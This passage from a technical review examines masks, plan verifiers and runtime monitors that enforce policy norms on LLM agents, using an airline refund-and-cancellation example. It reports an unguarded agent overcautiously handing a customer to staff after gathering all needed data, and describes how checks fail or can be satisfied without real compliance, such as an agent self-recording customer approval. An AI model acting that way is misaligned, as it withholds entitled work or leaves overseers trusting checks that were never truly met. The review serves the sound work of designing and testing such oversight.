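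When the airline rewrites a norm, it also has to decide whether the new version applies to earlier actions. Suppose it lowers the cap in N4 from $200 to $100 after the agent has paid $150. If the new cap applies to the whole trace, the session has already violated it and no continuation can comply. Agent-C would therefore reject every further call, including the confirmation for A. Soteria's monitor would allow the confirmation, because N4 doesn't restrict it. Applying the new cap only to later payments avoids the problem in both systems.

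Without such a check, the outcome depends on whether the model rereads the rules. In another of Kadu and colleagues' tasks, an insurer changes the payout limit after the agent has read it. Claude Opus 5 reread the policy without a reminder and succeeded 10 out of 10 times. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 1 out of 10 times, and 9 out of 10 when the approval step displayed the current policy, though this gain is not statistically significant after correction for all the tests in the paper.

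There is less evidence about consent. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that few benchmarks with changing stored information involve a consent boundary or recovery after a wrong action.

### Replanning with open obligations

An agent needs a new plan when its current plan has no usable branch for a result, a call keeps failing, or the request or a norm changes. Soteria writes a new plan at every turn of the conversation, whether or not any of these has happened. On the airline tasks, its median planning time per turn ranged from 0.42 seconds with Gemini 3 Flash to 2.67 seconds with Claude Opus 4.6.

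Models often replan badly. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 227 tasks in which something changes midway and ruins the obvious plan, such as ticket prices changing while the agent is buying the cheapest flight. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the models tested, at 35.39%, though stronger models have appeared since. Common mistakes were continuing as if nothing had changed, misidentifying the change, and not checking whether the new approach had worked.

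The old plan's certificate doesn't cover the new plan. The verifier has to check every path of the new plan against the current norms and tool contracts, starting from the session's current state. It can reuse sub-plans whose contracts and norms have not changed.

Suppose the agent has cancelled A, and the airline has paid the customer $150 in compensation today. Before the agent sends the confirmation, the customer asks it to cancel B too.

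| Norm | Where the session stands | What the new plan must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | No violation | Every refund goes to the original payment method |
| N2 for A | Permanently satisfied | Nothing |
| N2 for B | No status check yet | A clear check on B before B's cancellation |
| N3 for A | Confirmation owed | A confirmation for A on every path |
| N3 for B | Nothing owed | A confirmation for B on every path that cancels B |
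| N4 | $150 paid | At most $50 more today |

A monitor can supply most of the middle column from its trace, and the rest can come from the shared record of payments. The verifier needs this information before it checks a new plan, but Soteria's verifier starts each plan with empty call logs. It would therefore pass a new plan that handles B correctly but omits the confirmation for A. The monitor would report the missing confirmation, but only when the task ends. Copying the session's earlier calls into the logs before verification would let the verifier catch the omission. If no plan passes, the agent can still send the confirmation for A before it hands the case over.

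The model also needs a clear account of what remains to be done. In 120 runs with GPT-5, Chowdhury kept the completed work and varied what the model received. The model passed 11% of the tasks when given the full message history, no better than starting again, and 52% when given a fresh prompt stating what was done and what remained. Such a prompt should include the confirmation for A.

### Replanning for robots: STeP

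*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines monitoring and replanning for robot arms. GPT-5.4 translates an instruction into a signal temporal logic formula. The formula contains constraints that must hold throughout, such as avoiding an obstacle, and a sequence of goals with time windows. Software splits the formula into subtasks and copies every lasting constraint into each one. When the robot reaches a goal, the software drops it and moves on to the next.

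A monitor computes robustness scores during each subtask. It triggers replanning if the score for a safety constraint falls below a threshold, or if a time window closes before the robot reaches the goal. The model then receives the existing formula and plan, along with a log of recent images, robot positions and scores.

In one test, a ketchup bottle blocked a drawer that the robot had to close. The logged scores showed that the drawer had stopped at a fixed point while still open, which helped the model infer that the robot had to remove the bottle first. With up to three new plans per trial, the robot succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 without the log.

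Torshizi and colleagues also built LIBERO-Constrained, a benchmark of 49 simulated tasks with added requirements about space, order and time. They compared STeP with SmolVLA, a learned model that turns images and instructions directly into movements, and with VLM-MPC-Cost, a version of STeP without the temporal formulas.

| Method | Task completed | Constraint violated | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
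| SmolVLA | 35% | 53% | 14% |
| VLM-MPC-Cost | 27% | 55% | 20% |
| STeP | 88% | 20% | 80% |

These figures measure the whole system, not replanning alone, and the simulator supplied the exact position of every object. STeP still violated a constraint in a fifth of the tasks. Its controller balances the constraints against other aims, such as following a planned path, so it can violate a constraint. The monitor may request a new plan only after that happens. The controller also has a horizon of only 1.6 seconds. It can make the robot wait if it is early, but a deadline has little influence on the robot's movements until it is near, and a robot that has fallen behind may then be unable to catch up.

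## Comparing the three checks on the same tasks

Most studies of agent checks each test one system on its own set of tasks, which gives a designer little basis for choosing between placements. Three experiments are more useful because they keep the model and tasks fixed while changing where a check acts or adding a second check. None of them covers all three placements, and a non-exhaustive literature search in December 2026 found no study that does so with one model and one set of specifications. *PolicyGuard* (2026), for example, compares an unguarded agent with three guards on τ²-bench, but every guard acts on the finished tool call, so the study compares checkers at a single placement.

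This section compares the checks on two measures. Conformance is the share of tasks whose trace violates no specification. Safe success is the share of tasks that the agent finishes as requested with no violation. Kamath and colleagues call safe success "utility", while He and colleagues use that word for task completion, with or without a violation. Task completion can be much higher than safe success. In the tests of Soteria, an unguarded agent on GPT-5.4-mini completed 48% of the airline tasks but only 34% without a violation.

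### Erasing part of a call or requesting a new one

Agent-C can handle a rejected call by erasing its tokens or by resending the whole prompt. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods by running Qwen3-8B with each, using the same specifications and solver. The token counts are averages per call to the agent.

| | Retail: erase and continue | Retail: resend prompt | Airline: erase and continue | Airline: resend prompt |
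|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Safe success | 42.1% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Input tokens | 4,156 | 5,437 | 3,885 | 6,522 |
| Output tokens | 359 | 600 | 415 | 899 |
| Rejected tokens within the output | 18 | 257 | 23 | 498 |

The version that resends the prompt intervenes at the same point as a runtime monitor, after the call is complete but before it runs. Comparing the two versions therefore isolates the benefit of intervening while the model is still writing. Both versions gave full conformance, so intervening earlier did not make the agent safer. It did reduce the number of output tokens, and the rejected tokens account for nearly all of that difference.

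The gain in safe success is less certain, at about six tasks out of 115 in retail and one out of 50 for the airline. Kamath and colleagues ran each test three times and got almost identical scores, but they ran both the agent and the simulated customer at temperature 0, which makes a model nearly deterministic, so the repeats are weak evidence of how the two versions would compare on other tasks. The retail gap is 5.6 points, and with 115 tasks, each retail score has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

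All of Agent-C's results with commercial models come from the version that resends the prompt. On airline tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, conformance rose from 70% to 100% and safe success rose from 42.0% to 43.5%. With GPT-5, conformance rose from 71% to 100% and safe success rose from 38.0% to 42.8%. Checks on finished calls produced the improvement in these models, though Dantas and colleagues credit it to constrained decoding.

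### Adding a monitor to a verified plan

He and colleagues tested Soteria on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, adding one part at a time. Each row of the table includes the parts in the rows above it.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
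| Plan verification added | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| Sub-plans added | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| Monitor added | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Verifying the plans prevented violations in three more tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and one more with Gemini 3 Flash, but these differences could be due to chance. Only the monitor brought conformance to 100%.

The agent ran in guided mode, where the plan is advice it may ignore, and some plans had not passed every check. The results therefore don't show that plan verification is nearly worthless. In strict mode, which enforces the plan, conformance should follow from the proof as long as the tool contracts are right. He and colleagues give no results on how many tasks the agent would still complete in that mode.

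The choice of norms also favours the monitor, because the examples given for the 24 airline specifications all restrict a call, as N2 does. None of them is like N3, which requires a later action.

In the tests on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files, documents and other tools, one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The agent with Soteria never violated this rule. Soteria's monitor cannot have achieved that by blocking calls, because the rule requires a later action, so the plans are probably the reason. Writing fewer files may also have helped. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent wrote 62 files over the 43 tasks with Soteria, compared with 281 when unguarded. He et al. did not repeat the part-by-part test on Toolathlon, where it would have been most informative about plans.

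The monitor's effect on safe success is easier to interpret. In He and colleagues' tests with Gemini 3 Flash, adding the monitor left the number of completed tasks at 31 but reduced the number of those that included a violation from 12 to zero.

### Masking a format or validating the result

The largest comparison concerns data formats rather than norms. In *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick had models produce data for 9,558 real JSON schemas, which specify the fields the data must contain and the values allowed in them. The schemas come from a benchmark that *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* (2025) introduced to compare constrained-decoding tools. One method masked invalid tokens during generation. The other two let the model write freely, validated the finished output and allowed up to five retries, one from scratch and the other with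 the validator's error messages. A schema counts as covered if the output passes validation.

| Method | GPT-5 nano: covered | GPT-5 nano: time | Gemini 2.5 Flash: covered | Gemini 2.5 Flash: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 50.2% | 1.7 s | 77.9% | 1.9 s |
| Validate, retry from scratch | 94% | 4.1 s | 97% | 3.2 s |
| Validate, retry with error messages | 94% | 3.6 s | 98% | 3.1 s |

Retrying explains only a small part of the gap. On the first attempt, the unconstrained outputs covered 86% of the schemas with GPT-5 nano and 91% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Masking did badly because the software could not handle many of the schemas. Some schemas make one field depend on another, which a context-free grammar cannot express. Others need automata with too many states, or use features that a tool's developers have not implemented. With GPT-5 nano, masking covered 97.0% of one collection, while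 validation with error messages covered 98.8%. On the hardest collection from GitHub, masking covered 9.5% and validation with error messages covered 92.1%.

This looks like the opposite of the Agent-C result, where intervening during generation did slightly better than checking a finished call. The difference comes from the checkers. Agent-C's two versions share one solver and one set of formulas, so they can handle the same rules. In the JSON study, the validator supports the full schema language, but the mask supports only part of it. A designer choosing between a mask and a plan verifier should therefore find out which norms each can express before comparing their speed. An automaton handles N2 for one reservation easily, but a rule that matches amounts and reservation numbers across a long plan is often simpler to write as ordinary code.

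Error messages helped little on most collections, but they raised coverage by about four to six points on the two hardest GitHub collections. They may also help with plans that break several norms at once, because a retry without an explanation can fail again in many ways.

Several things limit how far the study applies to agents. Retrying in the study only takes more time, because nothing runs until the output passes. That is also true of a plan or a proposed call, but not of an executed payment. Models have also seen a lot of JSON in training. An airline's own plan language would be less familiar, so the share of valid first attempts would probably fall. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick say masking may remain the better choice for unfamiliar languages and for applications that cannot wait for a retry. They also count all schemas equally, although a company may mostly use simple ones.

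### Time and money

Kamath and colleagues measured the average time per task with Qwen3-32B, on a machine with four H100 GPUs. The ordinary tasks are the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. In the adversarial tasks, 17 for each domain, the simulated customer tries to get something the policy forbids. DynaGuard uses a second language model to judge each call against the written policy.

| Agent | Ordinary tasks | Adversarial tasks |
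|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | 333 s | 28 s |
| AgentSpec | 409 s | 25 s |
| Agent-C | 480 s | 50 s |
| DynaGuard | 494 s | 44 s |

In these figures, Agent-C takes 44% longer than an unguarded agent and 17% longer than AgentSpec on ordinary tasks, though Dantas and colleagues list its overhead as unquantified. AgentSpec evaluates its rules in milliseconds, so most of the 76 seconds it adds probably come from the model's extra work after it blocks an action. Some of Agent-C's added time must have the same cause.

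Time per task also makes an agent look efficient when it finishes quickly by breaking rules. Dividing that time by the share of tasks completed safely gives about 1,000 to 1,100 seconds per safe success with either Agent-C or AgentSpec, and about 1,500 without a guard.

Soteria's main overhead is planning. With GPT-5.4-mini, the median turn of a conversation took about half a second to plan and 0.9 seconds to execute, but one turn in a hundred took roughly 8 seconds or more to plan. With Claude Opus 4.6, planning typically took longer than execution and accounted for nearly two thirds of the model fees per turn. A customer in a chat would barely notice the typical delay but might notice the longest ones.

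The table gives the average fee per task in US dollars, from the tests by He and colleagues.

| Model | Airline: unguarded | Airline: Soteria | Toolathlon: unguarded | Toolathlon: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.020 | 0.134 | 0.212 | 0.037 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.076 | 0.132 | 0.341 | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.318 | 0.796 | 0.972 | 0.431 |

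On airline tasks, Soteria writes a new plan at every turn and costs between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much as the unguarded agent. A Toolathlon task has a single request, so Soteria writes only one plan, which saves more than it costs because the agent wastes fewer steps. An organisation could therefore save money by using Soteria for overnight document processing but spend more by using it for customer service.

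On the airline tasks, whether Soteria costs less per safe success than the unguarded agent depends on the model. With GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria cost about 21 cents and the unguarded agent 9 cents. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which seldom finished a task safely when unguarded, Soteria cost 19 cents and the unguarded agent 25 cents. These figures leave out the hours people spend preparing specifications, tool contracts and sub-plans.

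### Why the comparisons with AgentSpec mislead

Both teams also tested their systems against AgentSpec, the monitor that uses triggers and checks. These tests seem at first to compare placements too. The figures below come from Kamath and colleagues.

| Model and tasks | Unguarded: safe success | AgentSpec: safe success | Agent-C: safe success | AgentSpec: conformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5% | 37.4% | 53.3% | 84.1% |
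| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3% | 38.7% | 35.8% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, retail | 17.5% | 32.0% | 52.8% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, airline | 14.7% | 34.0% | 35.2% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 11.3% | 29.4% | 42.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 12.0% | 26.7% | 39.3% | 65.3% |

Agent-C conformed in every task, while AgentSpec fell 14 to 35 points short. AgentSpec also checks calls before they run, and a monitor that does so will block every cancellation made without a status check if it has a correct rule and the data to evaluate it. The gap therefore reflects what AgentSpec's rules covered, not where AgentSpec applied them. Kamath and colleagues report that it failed to enforce the restrictions on cancelling flights, and they criticise existing monitors for being unable to refer to the tools' own data. But AgentSpec's checks can call Python code, so another team might have achieved higher conformance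 with different rules.

AgentSpec also achieved higher safe success than Agent-C in one of the six settings, airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, although it broke rules in a fifth of those tasks. A lead of one or two tasks out of 50 is too small a reason to prefer AgentSpec, but it does show that stricter enforcement doesn't always produce more useful work. Kamath and colleagues do not report task completion separately, so it is unclear whether Agent-C stopped some tasks that would otherwise have finished.

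Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec in safe success shrank when the test was repeated. In the main test with GPT-5.4-mini, safe success on airline tasks was 60% with Soteria and 50% with AgentSpec. When He and colleagues ran both five times, they cut Soteria's planning retries from eight to three to save money. The averages were 50.8% for Soteria and 48.0% for AgentSpec, with 95% confidence intervals of 46.3–55.3% and 45.5–50.5%. The 2.8-point difference is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Soteria's higher score in the main test was due either to the extra retries or to luck. The difference in conformance held up better, at 100% for Soteria and 91.2% for AgentSpec.

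The gaps are much larger with stronger models, though they come from single runs. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 90.4% safe success on retail tasks with Soteria, compared with 46.5% for the best alternative, the unguarded agent. Enforcement can't explain the gap, because the unguarded agent completed only 53.5% of the tasks even when violations are ignored. It was too cautious. In one case, it looked up everything it needed for an exchange and then transferred the customer to a person. On tasks that required changing an order, it called the right tool only 57% of the time. Soteria's plans specified which tool to call and when.

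This benefit of planning comes at least as much from the content of the plans as from their verification. The other systems had the policy in prose and no library of standard procedures. Giving them the same procedures, unverified, would have separated the two effects.

On Toolathlon, the ranking depends on whether tasks completed with violations count. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 18.6% of the tasks, all without violations. The four alternatives completed between 20.9% and 30.2%, but at most 11.6% without violations. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Soteria completed 9.3%, and the alternatives completed 14.0% to 20.9%, with at most 4.7% free of violations. There were only 43 tasks, so the gap between 18.6% and 11.6% is just three tasks. Many of the rules concern good practice, such as listing a folder before writing to it. Someone who regards these as preferences might reasonably choose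 the agent that finishes more tasks, though the same choice would be indefensible for a rule about refunds.

### What 100% conformance leaves open

The teams that built Agent-C and Soteria also wrote the formulas that define a violation in their tests. When a monitor blocks every call that would break a formula, and the same formula later scores the trace, full conformance is close to guaranteed for safety properties. Full conformance shows that the software works, but whether the agent followed the airline's policy depends on how well the formulas capture that policy. If a rule has no formula, the monitor won't block a breach of it and the scoring won't count one. He et al. also revised their specifications while auditing the results, so the scoring was not fixed in advance.

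Soteria's formula for N2 can be stricter than the policy behind it. The formula accepts only one tool for checking flown flights, so it would count a violation even if an unguarded agent had established the same fact with the separate flight-status tool.

A formula can also be easier to satisfy than the policy it represents. The policies in τ-bench require the customer's explicit approval before some actions. To make this checkable, Kamath and colleagues added a tool that the agent calls to record the approval. The trace shows only the agent's record, so the agent can satisfy the formula even if the customer never approved.

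These errors affect every placement. Suppose a translator turns N2 into a formula that doesn't require the reservation numbers to match. A mask, a plan verifier and a monitor that use this formula will all accept the cancellation of A after a status check on B. Using all three together would not help, because they would all contain the same error.

Dantas and colleagues consider translation the main bottleneck in the field. On the planning benchmark they cite, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were well formed, but only about a quarter had the right meaning. These percentages shouldn't be read as today's error rate for norms, because the models tested are now far behind the best ones and describing a planning problem is a different task from stating a norm. The gap between form and meaning is the more lasting finding. For temporal logic, leading models produced well-formed formulas more than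 90% of the time, but no study in the survey achieved an error rate below 10% for meaning in open-ended domains. A program can detect malformed formulas, but someone who knows the policy has to check that a formula means the right thing.

Dantas and colleagues also graded the certainty of the evidence for nine of the field's main claims. Seven received the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means that larger studies would probably find substantially different figures. One of these seven claims is that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains. The evidence comes from Agent-C and AgentSpec, both tested on narrow sets of tasks. The proofs are a better reason than the number of test runs to be confident of conformance with a given formula. The low grade is more worrying for safe success, which no theorem covers. Results on safe success already conflict. The study of the "verifier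 tax" used the same benchmark as Agent-C, with other models and a language model as the checker, and found safe success below 5% in most settings.

The survey also has weaknesses. One person selected the studies, and when three of its authors repeated the search four months later, they found only 13 of the original 38 studies. But its criticism of benchmarks matches the gaps in these experiments. Dantas and colleagues found no benchmark that reports all three of the following measures: how many of a deployment's safety rules a system can express, how often it succeeds safely and how much time it adds. To compare placements, a benchmark would also need specifications from someone who built none of the systems, and the same plans and procedures for every agent.

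## Assigning norms to checks and combining them

Since no experiment compares all three placements on the same tasks, a designer has to choose a placement based on the properties of each norm and of the system around it. Six questions cover most of what matters. The first three determine where the main check goes, and the rest determine how to build it.

1. Can the airline undo the action? If not, put a check between the proposed call and its execution, even if the plan has passed verification, because the agent may leave the plan. If undoing it is cheap, as with a note added to a reservation, an audit afterwards may be enough.
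2. Does the norm need results that don't exist yet? If so, the final verdict has to wait until the agent proposes the call. A plan check can still confirm that the plan fetches the result and branches on it.
3. Does the norm contain an eventual obligation? If so, certify the plan, because a gate cannot guarantee a later action. Then add a component that can perform the action itself.
4. Does the designer have access to token probabilities? If so, a mask can prevent malformed calls and steps in the wrong order, which saves retries. If not, validate the finished text and request a new version when it fails.
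5. How much delay can the user tolerate? This limits the choice of checker.
6. How often does the world change? If other people or programs can change the data between the check and the action, the tool has to repeat the check in the same database transaction as the action. Otherwise the trace is enough.

Checks vary widely in how much delay they add. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles a written policy into rules for a gate that decides in microseconds. The distributed policy check in *SecureClaw* (2026) took about 150 to 170 milliseconds. A language model that judges calls is slower still. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt *PolicyGuard*, whose verifier rereads the dialogue before each call that changes something, simulated conversations took 74% longer on average. Skipping read-only calls, as *PolicyGuard* does, reduces this delay.

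### The airline's four norms

| Norm | Main check | Backup | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1, refund to original method | The monitor compares the destination with the payment method on file | The refund tool offers "original payment method" as its only destination | The airline may be unable to recover a refund, and the correct destination is in its database |
| N2, cancel only after a clear check | The monitor requires a clear check on the same reservation | The cancellation tool tests the flight status again in its own transaction | The result is unknown at planning time and can change after the check |
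| N3, confirm after cancelling | The plan verifier requires a confirmation on every path that cancels | A separate program sends a template message if the agent has not | A gate can block actions but cannot make the agent send a message |
| N4, at most $200 a day | The monitor reserves the amount in a shared counter at the moment of payment | A daily audit compares the counter with the payments made | Other sessions may pay the same customer at any time |

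A designer who controls decoding could replace N3's plan verifier with a mask on the plan, which gives the same guarantee and has the same limits. For the other norms, a mask or plan check mainly reduces the number of blocked actions.

The backups use different information or a different program from the main checks. For instance, the program that sends N3's message should keep running if the agent crashes, and N4's audit should read the bank's records, which include payments that bypassed the monitor.

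*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) provides a working example of the reservation for N4. Its monitor runs rules written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The monitor records each approved call before the tool runs. If the outcome is unknown, it keeps the reservation, including any quota the call used, and does not retry the call automatically.

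### When it pays to verify the plan first

Every block may end the task. Suppose a session has ten actions, the agent proposes a violation at each with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, and the monitor catches them all. The probability of a session without any block is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so about 40% of sessions meet at least one. If the agent recovers from each block with probability r, and a failed recovery ends the session, the probability of getting through is

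(1 − 0.05 · (1 − r))^10

This gives 67% if r is 21%, and 90% if r is 80%.

Sah and colleagues measured the 21% per session with an intervention, not per block. Used that way, it gives 68%, almost the same answer. The 21% is probably too low as a recovery rate, because their agents seldom completed a task even without a block.

Other measurements are also hard to transfer. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, agents met the missing requirement and then carried out the denied action in 5.5% of cases after a bare refusal, and in 9.1% when the monitor named the rule and gave a hint. But many denied actions should never run, and a session can succeed without them. In *SecureClaw*, letting the agent continue after a denial raised task completion by 16.0 points on one benchmark and 26.7 on another. A designer therefore has to measure r with the specific agent and tools being used.

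Verifying the plan first helps by lowering the 5%. The table shows the share of sessions that get through.

| Violating proposals per action | 21% recovery | 80% recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no plan check) | 67% | 90% |
| 4% | 73% | 92% |
| 1% | 92% | 98% |

For an agent that may depart from its plan, the 4% row is closer to the evidence. In tests by He and colleagues, plan verification without a monitor cut violations by only 23% with GPT-5.4-mini and 11% with Gemini 3 Flash.

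Whether the plan check is worth paying for depends on the cost of a lost session. With GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria cost 9.4 cents more per airline task than an unguarded agent. If the plan check accounts for all of that extra cost and lowers the rate from 5% to 4%, it pays for itself when a lost session costs more than about $1.65 at 21% recovery, or $5.10 at 80%. Handing a session over to a staff member could easily cost more than either amount.

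The formula weights all lost sessions equally, but a block halfway through a rebooking does more harm than a block on the first call. Tasks with irreversible early steps therefore gain more from verification than the table shows. N3 needs the plan check regardless of the recovery rate.

For some norms it may be easier to raise r. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search that looks for a small change to a denied call and proves that the policy allows the changed call. It found such a change for 88 of the 252 denials caused by wrong arguments, in a median of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the change was to refund the original payment method, which is the correction required under N1. They ran the search on recorded sessions, so it is not yet known how agents would respond to the corrected calls.

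### How layers fail together

Checks that work separately can still fail when combined. To make such failures visible, each log entry should record the layer, the rule and its version, the verdict and the time.

One cause is that two layers implement different readings of the same norm. Suppose the airline also requires the customer's approval before a cancellation, and the customer agrees to cancel A and B together. A verifier that lets one approval cover both will pass the plan, but a monitor that uses up the approval on A will block the cancellation of B. Yu and colleagues found that 66.3% of an unguarded airline agent's state-changing calls broke the airline policy clauses they encoded under the stricter reading, compared with 36.8% under the looser one. When the monitor has the stricter reading, the logs show the same rule repeatedly blocking steps of verified plans. If it has the looser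 reading, there are no such blocks, and someone has to evaluate the finished traces with both formulas to find the disagreement.

A mask can also remove the only compliant action. Suppose the agent has cancelled A, the customer withdraws consent to messages, and the airline accepts a note in the customer's online account instead. If nobody has added the note to the actions the mask allows, "confirm" may be the only option left, while the monitor blocks every message. The logs then show the same proposal being blocked repeatedly until the session reaches its limit. A problem caused by the mask alone is harder to spot, because the model never proposes the missing action. The software should log how much probability the mask removes at each step. If the mask removes nearly all the probability at the same point in many sessions, someone should inspect the constraint.

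Gates can have the same fault. In work by Yu and colleagues, a language model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that authenticate users. Their compiler fixes this by exempting the tools needed to satisfy the rule's own condition. But it checks one rule at a time, so two rules can still each block the tools needed to satisfy the other.

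A third failure is a timeout that acts as an approval. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the approval pauses, cancellations and timeouts of six open-source agent frameworks. None reliably stopped the actions it appeared to control. In five of the frameworks, an approval pause held back one action while another from the same step went ahead, so a person's rejection could come too late. The logs show an execution time earlier than the decision, or an execution with no decision.

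For N1, N2 and N4, the safe default is to block any call without a verdict. Sankar and colleagues apply this to missing data too, so their monitor blocks a call if any relevant rule cannot be evaluated. N3 should have the opposite default, with the backup program sending the message if no record shows that it went out, since a duplicate does less harm than no message.

Finally, a plan may have passed under an old policy. If the airline lowers the cap in N4 at noon, a plan verified at 11:58 may still offer the customer $200. A monitor with the new cap blocks the payment, possibly after the agent has promised it. If the runtime accepts the certificate and skips the monitor, the payment goes through. In the logs, the plan's policy version is older than the monitor's, and there is often a burst of blocks just after the update. The runtime can prevent this by comparing the versions before each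 step and requesting a new plan if they differ.

Human approvals can go out of date in the same way. Sankar and colleagues tie each approval to the exact action and its arguments, the state of the relevant data, and the details the person saw. Their monitor accepts each approval only once.

### Acceptance tests

Before deployment, the airline can test the combined system with planted violations, compliant traces, altered plans and injected tool failures. The table gives two examples of each.

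| Kind of test | Case | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Planted violation | The agent cancels A after a status check on B | The monitor blocks the call and gives N2 as the reason |
| Planted violation | The total is $150, and two sessions each try to pay $50 at the same moment | Only one payment goes through |
| Compliant trace | The agent checks, cancels, refunds and confirms A | The monitor blocks nothing |
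| Compliant trace | A payment brings the day's total to exactly $200 | The monitor allows it |
| Altered plan | One branch no longer contains the confirmation | The verifier rejects the plan under N3 |
| Altered plan | Two unrelated lookups change places | The verifier still accepts the plan |
| Tool failure | The cancellation succeeds but the reply never arrives | The runtime looks up A before retrying and records that a confirmation is owed |
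| Tool failure | The monitor crashes | No refund, cancellation or payment runs |

The reason for a rejection matters because a monitor that blocks everything would catch every planted violation. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets a good example by giving each test case an expected reason for rejection. The cases cover faults such as a wrong order of events, an outdated policy version or a dropped obligation.

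Such tests can take little time and computing power. *Text2NGAC* (2026), which extracts access rules from written policies, planted eight kinds of error in its rules to test its own verifier. The tests took about 18 seconds per data set, needed no language model, and exposed a gap in a verifier that the team had already released.

For a deterministic monitor, the variety of planted violations matters more than their number, because repeating a case gives the same result. If a language model judges the calls, the number matters too. Catching all of 59 randomly chosen violations supports a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1% requires catching all of 299. Both figures assume that later violations resemble the sample.

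Testing on compliant traces shows how much legitimate work blocking prevents, which testing on planted violations alone would miss. In one set of tests by Sankar and colleagues, a read-only configuration cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the completion rate of legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%.

Recorded sessions can supply the compliant traces. Yu and colleagues replay their rules over successful runs of an unguarded agent and count how often each rule would have blocked each tool. In a telecom domain, the agent was supposed to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the rule banned payment requests for overdue bills. The replay revealed the mistake by showing that the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. A person still has to review the blocked calls before counting them as false blocks, because successful runs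 can contain violations, as 52 of 239 did in the retail tests.

Running the verifier on deliberately altered plans tests whether it catches errors. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) defines fourteen standard alterations for multi-agent systems, such as changing an agent's permitted tools or its restrictions, and scores tests by the share of altered versions they detect. For the airline's plans, useful alterations include deleting a status check, replacing one reservation number with another, and changing "24 hours or less" to "less than 24 hours".

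*ToolMisuseBench* (2026) tests how agents handle tool failures by injecting repeatable timeouts and changes to tools' interfaces. Agents with repair logic recovered from about half of each type of failure, while a simpler agent recovered from none. But the repairing agents also committed more policy violations after interface changes, so a test should count violations as well as recoveries. Khan tests the framework without a language model, using small scripted workflows and a definition of failure fixed in advance, which separates faults in the software from variation in the model's behaviour.

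The last test has to run live because blocking changes what the agent does next. Ray recommends running the same tasks with and without the gate, and reporting whether the agent can see that the gate has blocked it. *AgentLTL* (2026) also records whether the model drops a blocked call or repeats it on the next turn. Models rarely repeated a blocked call, but blocking with a warning added about 6 tool calls per run for one model and 10 for another. The airline should allow for these extra calls when it sets time and turn limits, or the agent may run out of turns while recovering from a block.
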